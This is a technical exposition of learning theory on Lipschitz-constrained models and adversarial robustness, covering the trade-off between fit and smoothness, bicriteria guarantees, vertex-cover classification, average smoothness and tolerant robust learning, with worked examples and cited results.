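The best fit E(L) and its robust counterpart E_ρ(L), the lowest risks available under a limit L, cannot rise with L, because every function allowed at L = 1 is still allowed at L = 2. Under absolute loss, a function's robust risk exceeds its ordinary risk by at most Lρ, so

E(L) ≤ E_ρ(L) ≤ E(L) + Lρ.

On the right, E(L) falls and Lρ rises as L grows. How much fit a learner should give up for smoothness therefore depends on how fast E(L) falls.

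### Why each extra unit of L buys less

If the loss is a convex function of the prediction, as absolute, squared and hinge loss are, then E(L) is convex, so each further unit of L lowers it by no more than the unit before. To prove this, let f have the lowest risk among functions with Lipschitz constant at most L₁, let g have the lowest risk among those with constant at most L₂, and let h = (f + g)/2.

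1. |h(x) − h(z)| ≤ ½|f(x) − f(z)| + ½|g(x) − g(z)| ≤ ½(L₁ + L₂)·d(x, z), so the class with limit ½(L₁ + L₂) contains h.
2. |h(x) − y| ≤ ½|f(x) − y| + ½|g(x) − y|, so R(h) ≤ ½R(f) + ½R(g).
3. Halfway between L₁ and L₂, the best fit is therefore at most the average of E(L₁) and E(L₂).

The same argument works for unequal weights and for E_ρ(L). If the adversary picks a point z against h, the loss of h at z is at most the average of the losses of f and g at z, and each of those is at most that function's worst-case loss in the ball.

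For other losses, the lowest risk may not be convex in L. Suppose half the inputs are at 0 with label −1, half are at 1 with label +1, and the loss is 1 when the margin is below 1 and 0 otherwise. A constant score of 1 has zero loss on the +1 class, so its risk is 1/2. Zero loss on both classes requires the score to rise by at least 2 between the inputs, so the lowest risk is 1/2 for L < 2 and drops to 0 at L = 2.

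Raising L by one unit increases the Lρ term of the bound E(L) + Lρ by ρ and reduces E(L). For a convex loss, this reduction can only shrink as L grows, so the bound is lowest at the point where the reduction falls below ρ. A learner that minimises the penalised risk R(f) + ρ·Lip(f) from the previous section reaches this point without anyone fixing L in advance.

Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, study E(L) for strictly convex losses and prove that exactly one function attains it. They attach a Lagrange multiplier to the slope limit at each input. The multiplier is zero wherever the best function is less steep than the limit, so the constraint smooths the function only where it would otherwise be too steep. They also study the reverse problem of finding the smallest Lipschitz constant that keeps the loss below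 a given level. This constant depends only on the data distribution and the loss function, so no choice of architecture can get below it. In their experiment on images of handwritten digits, the limit had an effect only below about L = 175.

### Two points, worked in full

Let half of all inputs be at 0 with label 0 and half at 1 with label 1. The loss is absolute error and ρ = 0.2.

Only f(0) and f(1) affect the ordinary risk. The two errors add up to at least 1 − (f(1) − f(0)), which is at least 1 − L. Each error has weight 1/2, so the risk is at least (1 − L)/2, and f(x) = Lx attains this bound when L ≤ 1. Hence E(L) = (1 − L)/2 for L ≤ 1 and E(L) = 0 for L > 1.

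The adversary can move the input at 0 to 0.2 and the input at 1 to 0.8. These points are 0.6 apart, so the same argument gives a robust risk of at least (1 − 0.6L)/2. The *plateau function* attains this bound. It is constant up to 0.2, rises with slope L from 0.2 to 0.8, passing through 1/2 at x = 0.5, and is constant again after 0.8. Hence E_ρ(L) = (1 − 0.6L)/2 for L ≤ 5/3, and E_ρ(L) = 0 for larger L.

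| L | E(L) | E_ρ(L) | Bound E(L) + Lρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4/3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 5/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The bound is exact up to L = 1, since (1 − L)/2 + 0.2L = (1 − 0.6L)/2. It is lowest at L = 1, because up to that point each unit of L reduces the fit error by 0.5, which is more than the ρ it adds to the bound, and beyond it the fit cannot improve. The function f(x) = x, the smoothest perfect fit, minimises the bound and has a robust risk of 0.2.

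The lowest robust risk keeps falling after L = 1 and reaches 0 at L = 5/3. At that value, the plateau function is 0 up to 0.2 and 1 from 0.8 onwards, so no allowed move causes an error. The most robust function is therefore steeper than the smoothest perfect fit, but, like the steep function of the previous section, it has all its slope where the adversary cannot reach.

Extra slope can also do harm. Take the piecewise-linear function through (0, 0), (0.2, 1/3), (0.8, 2/3) and (1, 1), level outside [0, 1]. It fits both labels perfectly and has L = 5/3, like the plateau function, but its steep parts lie next to the data. Moving the input from 0 to 0.2, or from 1 to 0.8, causes an error of 1/3. The robust risk is therefore 1/3, which equals Lρ, the most that the bound allows. A learner that minimises ordinary risk subject to L ≤ 5/3 could return either function. To rule this one out, it would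 have to minimise the robust risk itself.

The example also shows that the bound is a poor guide to choosing L as the adversary gets stronger. For a robust risk of 0, the plateau function needs L = 1/(1 − 2ρ), which is 5/3 at ρ = 0.2 and 5 at ρ = 0.4, so a larger ρ requires a steeper function. (At ρ = 0.5 the adversary can move both inputs to the midpoint, and no function does better than 1/2.) The bound, however, is lowest at L = 1 for every ρ between 0 and 0.5, and at L = 0 for any larger ρ. At ρ = 0.4, minimising the bound gives f(x) = x, which has robust risk 0.4, although 0 is possible.

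With more data, the choice of L also decides which examples to fit. Add a second pair of inputs, at 10 with label 0 and at 10.25 with label 1, and give each of the four points a quarter of the probability. The close pair needs a slope of 4, so

E(L) = (1 − L)/4 + (1 − L/4)/4,

with each term cut off at zero. A unit of L buys 0.3125 of fit up to L = 1 and only 0.0625 between 1 and 4. At ρ = 0.1 the bound is lowest at L = 1, which leaves a risk of 0.1875, all of it from the close pair. At ρ = 0.05 it is lowest at L = 4, where the function fits everything.

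### Dividing a score by L

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) raises a strong objection to this trade-off for classifiers. Any ordinary neural network g has a finite Lipschitz constant L, even if its value is unknown. The network g/L then has constant 1 and assigns every input to the same class as g, so it has the same accuracy and robustness. If only the sign of the score counts, a Lipschitz limit therefore seems not to reduce accuracy. With labels −1 and +1 on the two points above, the lowest classification error is 0 for every Lipschitz limit above 0.

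Dividing the scores after training does not change the certified radius either. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) note in *LiST* that this shrinks the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

Béthune and colleagues also prove that 1-Lipschitz functions can represent any decision boundary. Let a classifier answer +1 on one closed, bounded set and −1 on another, with some gap between them, however narrow. Call the points equally far from both sets the boundary, and let f(x) be the distance from x to the boundary, with a plus sign on the side of the first set and a minus sign on the other. This signed distance gives the right answer on both sets, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1:

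1. If x and z lie on the same side, the triangle inequality says that their distances to the boundary differ by at most d(x, z).
2. If they lie on opposite sides, the straight line from x to z crosses the boundary at some point w. Then |f(x) − f(z)| is the sum of the two distances to the boundary, which is at most d(x, w) + d(w, z) = d(x, z).

Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved that a certain type of 1-Lipschitz neural network can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. Béthune and colleagues use this theorem to show that when a gap separates the classes, some network of this type makes no errors. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if the gap is wide enough, there is also a classifier with no robust errors.

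A Lipschitz constraint limits how steeply the score changes across the decision boundary, but the boundary can have any shape. Two experiments support this. In one, a 1-Lipschitz network learned a boundary in the shape of a Koch snowflake, a curve with corners on ever smaller scales. In the other, a 1-Lipschitz network reached 99.96% accuracy on randomly assigned labels for CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Random labels follow no pattern, so the network must have memorised the label of nearly every image.

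### The scale of the loss

Why, then, did 1-Lipschitz networks have a reputation for poor accuracy? Béthune and colleagues put much of the blame on the loss function. In place of classification error, training usually minimises a substitute such as the cross-entropy

log(1 + exp(−τ·y·f(x))).

The number τ is the temperature, and most software sets it to 1 by default. For two equally likely points at distance 1 with labels −1 and +1, the best scores under a limit L are −L/2 and L/2, so the lowest cross-entropy is

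E(L) = log(1 + exp(−τL/2)).

Only the product τL matters here, so doubling the temperature has the same effect as doubling the limit on L.

This loss is above zero for every finite L, even though the classification error is already 0. An unconstrained network can always lower the loss by scaling up its scores. Béthune and colleagues prove that if training drives the cross-entropy to zero, the Lipschitz constant must grow without limit. When they trained an ordinary network on handwritten digits, the spectral norm of its weights (the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector) grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

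With only two points, τ changes the loss but never the decisions. With more points, τ also changes the decisions when the limit on slope prevents the function from fitting every example well. Suppose the inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, with labels −1, +1, −1 and +1 and probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and let L = 1.

When τ is small, the cross-entropy is close to log 2 − τm/2, where m is the margin, so training maximises the average margin. At τ = 0.1 the best function is the straight line x − 1.5. Its margins are 1.5 at the outer points and −0.5 at the inner ones, so it misclassifies 40% of inputs. When τ is large, the loss depends mostly on the smallest margins. At τ = 10 the best function zigzags and makes no errors, with margins of 0.52 at the outer points and 0.48 at the inner ones. The error rate falls from 40% to zero at τ = log 2, or about 0.69.

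Neither function is better against every adversary. At ρ = 0.4, the zigzag has robust error 0 and the line has 0.4. At ρ = 1, the adversary can move any input onto a neighbour with the opposite label, so the zigzag has robust error 1, while the line still has 0.4. Both functions have L = 1, so the scale of the loss alone determines the trade-off.

Béthune and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Raising the temperature made a small 1-Lipschitz network more accurate but less robust, and with a suitable setting such a network reached 88.2% validation accuracy. At the other extreme, they prove that a 1-Lipschitz classifier with the largest possible average margin can have an error close to 1/2, even when the classes do not overlap. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses the temperature in the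 same way for networks that label every pixel of an image.

Chiron and colleagues instead fixed the scale of the loss and varied L. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, as percentages of test images. The attack could move an image by 0.5 in Euclidean distance, and the certificates are for a radius of 0.14.

| Limit on L | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
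| 1 | 63.1 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 32.8 | 0.8 |

Accuracy rises steadily as L increases, but both measures of robustness peak at L = 4. At L = 1 the networks misclassify so many unaltered images that they also do worse under attack. The decline in robustness after L = 4 resembles the rise of the bound E(L) + Lρ past its minimum. The lowest robust risk in the class cannot rise with L, so the decline must come from the training, which optimised fit on unaltered images and did nothing to keep the extra slope away from the data.

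### Where smoothness still costs fit

Regression does involve a trade-off between fit and smoothness, as Béthune and colleagues accept. The labels fix the scale of the predictions, so dividing a function by its Lipschitz constant L would make its predictions wrong. For example, no 1-Lipschitz function can equal 0 at one point and 1 at another half a unit away.

The problem affects systems that combine regression with classification, such as object detectors, which name the objects in an image (classification) and predict the coordinates of a box around each one (regression). In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) limited the Lipschitz constant of a detector's classification part but left the final box-predicting part unconstrained, because they consider it an open question whether Lipschitz networks can do regression. The detector's score for finding and naming objects (out of 100)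 still fell, by an amount that varied widely between datasets. It dropped from 78.7 to 56.6 on the varied photographs of Pascal VOC, but only from 79.8 to 76.8 on the street scenes of KITTI. Some of the loss may have another cause, since the constrained network could not start from pretrained weights.

For classifiers, the trade-off remains when the loss requires a margin. With labels −1 and +1 on two equally likely points at distance 1, the lowest hinge loss is 1 − L/2. At L = 1 it is 1/2, even though both points are classified correctly. If the required margin is m instead of 1, the minimum becomes m − L/2, which reaches zero at L = 2m. A limit of L = 1 therefore doesn't raise the minimum loss when m is 1/2 or less. The trade-off depends on the ratio of the margin to L. *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* (von Luxburg and Bousquet, 2004) makes a similar point by interpreting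 1/L as the size of a margin.

This ratio is the certified radius, so a classifier gives up fit in exchange for robustness. If the required radius is more than half the distance between opposite classes, the classifier must misclassify some points or leave them with too small a margin.

Krishnan and colleagues found that the classifier's margins shrank well before its decisions changed. Their data were points on a chessboard pattern, labelled by the colour of the square. They let the training loss rise in steps above its minimum and found the smoothest function at each step. The classifier's confidence fell steadily as the loss rose, but test accuracy stayed at 0.93 until the extra loss reached 0.25, when accuracy dropped to 0.54.

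Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing*, offer a general lower bound on the margin loss of Lipschitz networks. With probability at least 1 − δ over n training examples,

average margin loss ≥ P − 2C − 3·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

P is the probability of an error on a new input, and C is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels. For a margin threshold γ, C is at most L/γ times the average length of an input vector. A smaller L therefore raises the lower bound on the training loss.

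The bound agrees in direction with the two-point calculation, but it is weak. If inputs have average length 10 and L = γ = 1, it subtracts 20 from a probability, so the result is negative and rules out nothing. The bound is also a rearrangement of a standard bound on test error. It implies that a smooth class cannot fit the training data much better than it predicts new data, which does not prevent a good fit if P is small.

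One practical response is a loss that gives less weight to examples whose margins are already large, so that training can use the limited slope for the others. On CIFAR-100, this loss raised the median certified radius to 0.284, from 0.258 with cross-entropy. An alternative loss that rewards every margin without limit reached 0.275, but the radii were spread less evenly.

In practice, people choose L by experiment. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), which studies networks that classify an input by comparing it with stored examples, uses L = 0.032, roughly the smallest value that leaves accuracy almost intact. Chiron and colleagues adjust L during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy, which gives L ≈ 35 on CIFAR-10. The two methods limit different parts of the network and use different losses, so their values of L are on different scales.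 The second value is about a thousand times the first, but that does not mean the second network is a thousand times less robust.

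## Approximate minimisers and bicriteria guarantees

Finding the best L-Lipschitz function can take too long, so many algorithms return a function that is nearly as accurate and nearly satisfies the Lipschitz limit. A bicriteria guarantee ensures that the returned function f has Lipschitz constant at most bL and ordinary risk at most a·E(L) + ε, where a and b are at least 1. With a = 1.1, b = 2 and ε = 0, for example, f may have a Lipschitz constant of up to 2L and a risk up to 10% above the lowest risk among L-Lipschitz functions. Such an f is also protected against an adversary, even if it was trained without perturbed inputs.

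### The bicriteria lemma

Let the loss be absolute error, and let f satisfy Lip(f) ≤ bL and R(f) ≤ a·E(L) + ε. Then

R_ρ(f) ≤ a·E_ρ(L) + bLρ + ε.

The proof combines two facts from earlier sections:

1. An adversary can change the output of f by at most bLρ, so R_ρ(f) ≤ R(f) + bLρ.
2. The assumption on R(f) turns this into R_ρ(f) ≤ a·E(L) + bLρ + ε.
3. Robust risk is never below ordinary risk, so E(L) ≤ E_ρ(L), and the lemma follows.

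Suppose E(L) = 0.10, E_ρ(L) = 0.12, L = 1 and ρ = 0.05, and an algorithm achieves a = 1.1, b = 2 and ε = 0.01. The lemma bounds the robust risk by 0.132 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.242, while the inequality in step 2 gives 0.22. The lemma's bound is looser because E_ρ(L) already includes some of the adversary's damage, and the lemma adds bLρ to it. In the earlier example with labels y = 3x and ρ = 0.1, step 2 gives the exact robust risk of f(x) = 3x, which is 0.3. If the inputs are uniform on a long interval, no function has noticeably lower robust risk, so the lemma gives nearly 0.6.

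The factor b matters little when the perturbation radius is small, because it multiplies only Lρ, but a multiplies the risk itself. If noisy labels keep E(L) at 0.1, then a = 10 allows a risk of 1, which makes the guarantee useless when labels lie between 0 and 1.

In general, the additive term bLρ is needed whatever the value of a. In the two-point example of the previous section, one perfect fit has robust risk Lρ = 1/3, although the lowest robust risk for that L is 0. Without the additive term, the bound would be 0 for every a, which this fit exceeds.

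The lemma holds for every distribution, including the empirical distribution of the sample. If a standard result shows that R(f) exceeds R̂(f) by at most g, then R_ρ(f) ≤ R̂(f) + g + bLρ, so bounding robust risk on new data requires no separate sampling theory.

### Regression as a convex program

Since McShane's formula supplies the values everywhere else, the learner only has to compute a fitted value zᵢ for each sample point. For a given L, the best values solve

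minimise (1/n) Σᵢ |zᵢ − yᵢ| subject to |zᵢ − zⱼ| ≤ L·d(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair i, j.

This problem is convex, and adding one variable per error turns it into a linear program. With squared loss, it is a quadratic program.

Suppose the inputs 0, 0.2 and 1 have labels 0, 0.8 and 1, and L = 1. The first two fitted values can differ by at most 0.2 while their labels differ by 0.8, so their errors add up to at least 0.6 and the empirical risk is at least 0.2. The function f(x) = x attains this. At ρ = 0.1 its robust risk is at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Even without the Lipschitz constraint, no function has robust risk below 0.267, because the adversary can move the inputs 0 and 0.2 to the same point, 0.1, where the two errors add up to at least 0.8. The program's solution, computed without accounting for the adversary, is therefore within 0.034 of the best robust risk.

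The difficulty is the number of constraints. A sample of 10,000 points has about 50 million pairs, and Gottlieb and colleagues put the running time of the direct approach at order n³. They reduce it as follows:

1. Build a spanner, a sparse network of links between sample points in which the shortest route between any two points is at most 1 + δ times their distance.
2. Keep the constraint only for linked pairs. Along a route, the permitted changes add up to at most L times the length of the route, so any two fitted values still differ by at most (1 + δ)·L·d(xᵢ, xⱼ).
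3. Pass the reduced program to a fast approximate solver.

In a space of low doubling dimension, each point needs only a few links, however large n is. For precision η and doubling dimension k, the total running time is η^(−O(k))·n·ln³n, where O(k) is a constant multiple of k. This is nearly linear in n, but the first factor grows exponentially with k. If the constant were 1 and η were 0.1, that factor would be 10 for k = 1 and ten billion for k = 10.

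The user does not need to know L in advance, because the algorithm tries a grid of values and selects the one with the lowest upper bound on the true risk. This bound consists of the empirical risk, a 4η term for the lost precision, and sampling terms. The main sampling term falls as 1/√n but grows as a power of L/η, with an exponent that rises with the doubling dimension. Besides limiting the adversary, a small L therefore makes the sample a better guide to new data.

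Because the solver is approximate, its fitted values satisfy only |zᵢ − zⱼ| ≤ L·d(xᵢ, xⱼ) + η². The slope between two sample points that almost coincide could therefore be very large, and the lemma would not apply. In their proof, Gottlieb and colleagues fix this by keeping only sample points at least η/L apart, chosen so that every other sample point is near a kept one. They then divide the fitted values at the kept points by 1 + η and extend the result to the remaining points. The new function has Lipschitz constant at most L and differs from the old fitted values by less than 4η, so the lemma holds with another 4η added to ε.

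To predict at a new point, McShane's formula needs the distance to every kept sample point. Gottlieb and colleagues also give an approximate method that takes time η^(−O(k))·ln n. It rounds the fitted values to about 2/η levels, finds an approximate nearest neighbour at each level and predicts from these few points. They warn that its predictions at two different points may not come from any single nearly Lipschitz function. This is harmless for ordinary prediction, but the lemma assumes that one Lipschitz function produces every prediction, so McShane's slower formula is safer against an adversary.

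*A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) gives an alternative that requires no optimisation. The method splits the sample into reference points and a second block of examples, and at each reference point it averages nearby labels from the second block. An upward and a downward cone of slope L start from each average, and the prediction at any point is the midpoint between the lowest upward cone and the highest downward cone. For a target precision of 0.1 and L = 1, each average uses 100 labels from within a distance of 0.05.

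The formula is exactly L-Lipschitz. If the labels are a 1-Lipschitz function plus independent noise, the formula is close to that function at every point with high probability, given enough data. When the noise also has median zero, the true function has the lowest absolute risk, so the lemma applies with a = b = 1 and ε equal to the formula's largest error. The convex program does not assume that the labels come from a Lipschitz function.

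### Classification by giving up points

Gottlieb and colleagues use a margin threshold of 1 for two classes, so the scores of a correct positive and a correct negative example differ by at least 2. If the score is L-Lipschitz, the two examples must lie at least 2/L apart. Conversely, if every opposite pair in a set of examples is at least 2/L apart, McShane's extension of the labels ±1 is L-Lipschitz and has margin 1 on the whole set. Training therefore amounts to choosing which examples need not meet the margin, so that the opposite pairs among the rest are at least 2/L apart.

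We can draw a graph with one vertex per example and an edge between any two examples of opposite classes that are closer than 2/L. The learner must give up at least one end of every edge, so the smallest set of examples it can give up is a minimum vertex cover, the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge.

Finding a smallest vertex cover is hard in general, but here every edge joins a positive example to a negative one, so the graph is bipartite. A matching is a set of edges that share no endpoints. Any cover must contain a different vertex for each of these edges, so no cover is smaller than the largest matching. By König's theorem, the smallest cover and the largest matching have the same size in a bipartite graph, and there are fast algorithms for finding a largest matching.

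Let the positive examples be at 0, 0.9 and 2.0 on the real line, and the negative ones at 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0.

| L | Required distance 2/L | Pairs that are too close | Points given up | Certified radius of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.0; 0.9 and 1.2; 2.0 and 1.2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 and 1.0; 0.9 and 1.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.1 | none | 0 | 0.05 |

At L = 2 the edges from 0.9 to 1.0 and from 2.0 to 1.2 form a matching of size 2, so no single point covers both. At L = 2.5 the point 0.9 covers both remaining edges. Keeping that point requires L = 20, which cuts the certified radius of the other five to an eighth of its value at L = 2.5. Below L = 2 the learner must give up three points, no better than a constant score does.

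A point that the learner gives up may still receive the right label. One minimum cover at L = 2 consists of 0.9 and 1.2. The score is then piecewise linear with slopes ±2, passing through +1 at 0, −1 at 1.0, +1 at 2.0 and −1 at 3.0. At 1.2 it equals −0.6, which has the correct sign but too small a margin, so the ordinary error is 1/6 rather than 2/6. The other two minimum covers, 0.9 with 2.0 and 1.0 with 1.2, each lead to two misclassified points. The matching algorithm does not favour the first cover over these.

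In Euclidean space, no method achieves lower robust error on the sample than this one, even if it doesn't use Lipschitz functions. If two examples with opposite labels are at most 2ρ apart, their midpoint is within ρ of both, so every classifier makes a robust error on at least one of them. The examples on which a classifier makes robust errors therefore cover every such pair. For ρ just below 1/L, these pairs are exactly the edges of the graph, so no classifier makes fewer robust errors than there are examples in the minimum cover.

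The learner still has to choose L. The smallest number of points given up, m(L), changes only when L passes 2/d(xᵢ, xⱼ) for some opposite pair, which leaves at most about n² values to try. Gottlieb and colleagues choose the L that minimises an upper bound on the error for new data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

P[error] ≤ m(L)/n + √( (2/n)·( D·ln(34en/D)·log₂(578n) + ln(4/δ) ) ), where D = (16·L·diameter)ᵏ.

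D bounds the complexity of the class and grows exponentially with the doubling dimension k. For L = 2.5, diameter 1, δ = 0.05 and a million examples, the square root is about 0.18 when k = 1 but slightly above 1 when k = 2, which makes the bound useless for k = 2 at that sample size. The bound applies to ordinary error, and minimising it gives a value of L that suits the sample size. Robustness to an adversary with a known ρ may require a smaller L, since the certified radius is 1/L.

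Faster versions accept a slightly worse value of this bound:

| Method | Running time | Bound on new errors |
|---|---|---|
| Largest matching at every critical L | n^4.373 | lowest possible |
| Largest matching on a grid of L | (k/ε)·n^2.373·log n | within a factor 1 + ε |
| Greedy cover on a grid of L | k·n²·log n | within a factor 2 |
| Greedy cover on grouped points | 2^O(k)·n·log n + (k/ε)^O(k)·n | within a factor 2(1 + ε) |

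The greedy method repeatedly picks an edge and gives up both of its ends. A minimum cover must contain at least one of the two, so the method gives up at most twice as many points as necessary. In the example at L = 2, it might pick the edge from 0.9 to 1.0 and then the one from 1.2 to 2.0, giving up four of the six points when two are enough.

The method in the last row groups nearby points and compares groups instead of individual pairs of points. It may miss opposite pairs that are slightly too close, so the Lipschitz constant rises to L/(1 − 4ε/k), while the number of points given up at most doubles. This is a bicriteria guarantee with a = 2 and b slightly above 1. The higher constant reduces the certified radius by the same small factor.

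### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the graph whose edges join differently labelled examples that are too close together need not be bipartite. Suppose three examples of three different classes lie at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and different classes must be at least 0.3 apart. Every pair is too close, so the learner must give up two points, but the largest matching contains only one edge. König's theorem, which makes these two numbers equal in bipartite graphs, therefore doesn't apply, and the exact algorithm that relies on it fails.

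In a general metric space the problem is NP-hard for three classes. Minimum vertex cover is NP-hard on graphs whose vertices have three colours with no edge between vertices of the same colour. Any such graph can arise from data if its vertices are the data points, its colours are the classes, and the distance is 1 between joined points and 2 between all other pairs. These distances obey the triangle inequality.

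The greedy method still works, since its factor of 2 holds for every graph. The certificate also still works when kept examples of different classes are at least 2r apart and the classifier returns the label of the nearest kept example. If a kept example moves by less than r, it is still closer to its old position than to any kept example of another class, so the classifier gives it the same label.

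### Average smoothness

A single close pair of opposite examples forced L up to 20 in the example above, even though most of the points were far from the other class. Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich (2020), in *Functions with average smoothness*, limit an average slope instead of the largest one. They define the local slope of f at x as

Λ_f(x) = max over z ≠ x of |f(x) − f(z)| / d(x, z).

The Lipschitz constant is the largest local slope Λ_f(x). The strong mean is the average of Λ_f(x) over random inputs. The weak mean is the largest value of t·P[Λ_f(x) ≥ t] over all t > 0. By Markov's inequality, the weak mean is at most the strong mean, and the strong mean is at most the Lipschitz constant.

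A perfect fit to the six examples has local slopes 2, 20 and 2.5 at the positive points and 20, 6.7 and 2 at the negative ones. Its Lipschitz constant is 20, but its strong mean is 8.9 and its weak mean is 6.7. The three measures can be much further apart. For example, with uniform inputs on [0, 1], a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 has local slope 1/|x − 0.5|. Its Lipschitz constant and strong mean are infinite, but its weak mean is 2.

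Ashlagi and colleagues study prediction on unaltered inputs, but the strong mean also limits an adversary. Moving x by at most ρ changes the output by at most ρ·Λ_f(x), and averaging over x gives

R_ρ(f) ≤ R(f) + ρ·(strong mean of f).

For the perfect fit at ρ = 0.02, this bound is 0.18, compared with Lρ = 0.4. Joining neighbouring examples with straight lines gives an actual robust risk of 0.16. The weak mean limits the boundary volume of a classifier with outputs 0 and 1. If the label changes within distance ρ of a point, the local slope there is at least 1/ρ, and the probability of such a slope is at most ρ times the weak mean. For the jump function at ρ = 0.1, this gives a bound of 0.2, which equals the actual boundary volume.

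Regression under the strong mean remains a linear program. Each sample point has its own slope limit Lᵢ, and the program constrains only the average of these limits. For any c > 0, Ashlagi and colleagues compute in time O((n/c)²·log n) a solution whose empirical risk is at most 1 + c times the minimum.

Smoothness at the sample points also does not guarantee smoothness between them. The learner can discard the steepest fraction ε of the sample, thin out the rest and extend the function from the remaining points. The strong mean over the whole space is then at most five times its value on the sample, with high probability, and the average fitted value changes by at most 3ε·max(1, L). The theorem requires at least (8/ε)^(k+2) examples, which at ε = 0.1 is 512,000 for k = 1 and about 41 million for k = 2.

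For classification, the natural approach under the strong mean is to remove the fewest points that bring the average slope down to L. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that this removal problem is NP-hard, though some other route to a smooth classifier might still be efficient. Under the weak mean they obtain a bicriteria guarantee. The labels are 0 and 1, and the learner may change any label to a number between 0 and 1. The task is to change as few as possible while keeping the weak mean on the sample at most L. In their (a, b) guarantee,

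- a relaxes the number of changed labels, so if m changes suffice, the algorithm makes at most a·m;
- b relaxes the slope, so the weak mean on the sample may rise to about bL.

They achieve a = 2^O(k)·log n and a constant b, in time O(n²) + 2^O(k)·n·log²n. The algorithm treats steep slopes one scale at a time:

1. For a slope tL, where t = 1, 2, 4 and so on, group the sample points into small clusters with a width proportional to 1/(tL).
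2. Mark the clusters that have a cluster of the other class nearby. Their points are too steep at this scale.
3. Estimate the cost of smoothing each marked cluster as the number of nearby points in the smaller of the two classes.
4. Smooth a cheap selection of clusters, leaving as many steep points as the weak mean permits at this scale.
5. Combine the changes from all scales. There are about log n scales, which is where the factor log n in a comes from.

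A point that keeps its label changes class under attack only if f moves by at least 1/2 within distance ρ, which requires a local slope of at least 1/(2ρ). The robust error on the sample is therefore at most a·m/n + 2bLρ, a classification counterpart of the bicriteria lemma. Because a is large, this bound is useful only when m/n is small. With 10,000 examples, log₂ n alone is about 13, so if the best solution changes 1% of the labels, the guarantee allows at least 13%. If it changes 10%, the guarantee allows more than 100% and is vacuous.

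### Relaxing the radius instead

The other quantity that a guarantee can relax is the radius. A tolerant learner faces an adversary with radius ρ but competes with the best hypothesis at a slightly larger radius. For a class H of classifiers and a tolerance γ > 0, it must return an f with

R_ρ(f) ≤ (lowest R_{(1+γ)ρ}(h) among all h in H) + ε.

With ρ = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, the learner must withstand moves of 0.1 about as well as the best hypothesis withstands moves of 0.12. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2022) introduced this definition for learning, arguing that there is little point in competing at one precise perturbation radius because nobody knows the right one exactly. The fast vertex-cover method above already gives a guarantee of this form on the sample, since it makes at most twice as many robust errors at radius ρ as the best classifier makes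 at a slightly larger radius.

Tolerant learning applies to any class with a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds on a line that all put the positive side on the right, the VC dimension is 1. The classifiers in such a class need not have smooth scores, so the bicriteria lemma does not help. The learner has to create smoothness itself, and Ashtiani and colleagues analyse a common way of doing so, called perturb-and-smooth:

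1. Move each training input to a random nearby point.
2. Find the hypothesis with the fewest ordinary errors on the moved sample.
3. At a new input, return the majority label of that hypothesis over the surrounding points.

If some hypothesis has no robust error at radius (1+γ)ρ, this procedure succeeds with about v·(1 + 1/γ)^O(k)/ε examples, where v is the VC dimension and k the doubling dimension. Without tolerance it can fail. The sample size grows exponentially with k. For γ = 0.1, the factor 11ᵏ is 121 when k = 2 and about 26 billion when k = 10. A more complicated algorithm in the same paper needs about k·v·log(1 + 1/γ)/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, and works even when no hypothesis is perfect. For the same γ and k = 10, k·log(1 + 1/γ) is only about 24.

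*Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) considers perturbation regions of any shape and enlarges them by a fixed distance γ instead of a percentage. According to Ashtiani and colleagues, the number of examples that a slightly modified robust empirical risk minimiser needs is then polynomial in both dimensions, but only for "regular" classes. Roughly speaking, no hypothesis in such a class labels an arbitrarily small spot differently from its surroundings.

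Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, removed this condition. When some hypothesis is perfect at the larger radius, their learner finds a hypothesis h with no robust errors on the sample at radius (1+γ)ρ. At each new input z it then returns the majority label of h within distance γρ of z. In Euclidean space with k dimensions, the argument runs as follows:

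1. Inside the large ball around each input, choose a finite set of test points such that any hypothesis with a label on at least a fraction η of the ball gives that label to some test point.
2. With N test points per ball, the class of robust losses on these points has VC dimension at most v·log N. Standard theory then shows that for most new inputs x, h is right at every test point, so it is wrong on less than a fraction η of the large ball.
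3. Let the adversary move x to z. The ball of radius γρ around z lies inside the large ball and fills a fraction (γ/(1+γ))ᵏ of it. If η is at most half that fraction, h is right on most of the small ball, and the majority vote is correct.

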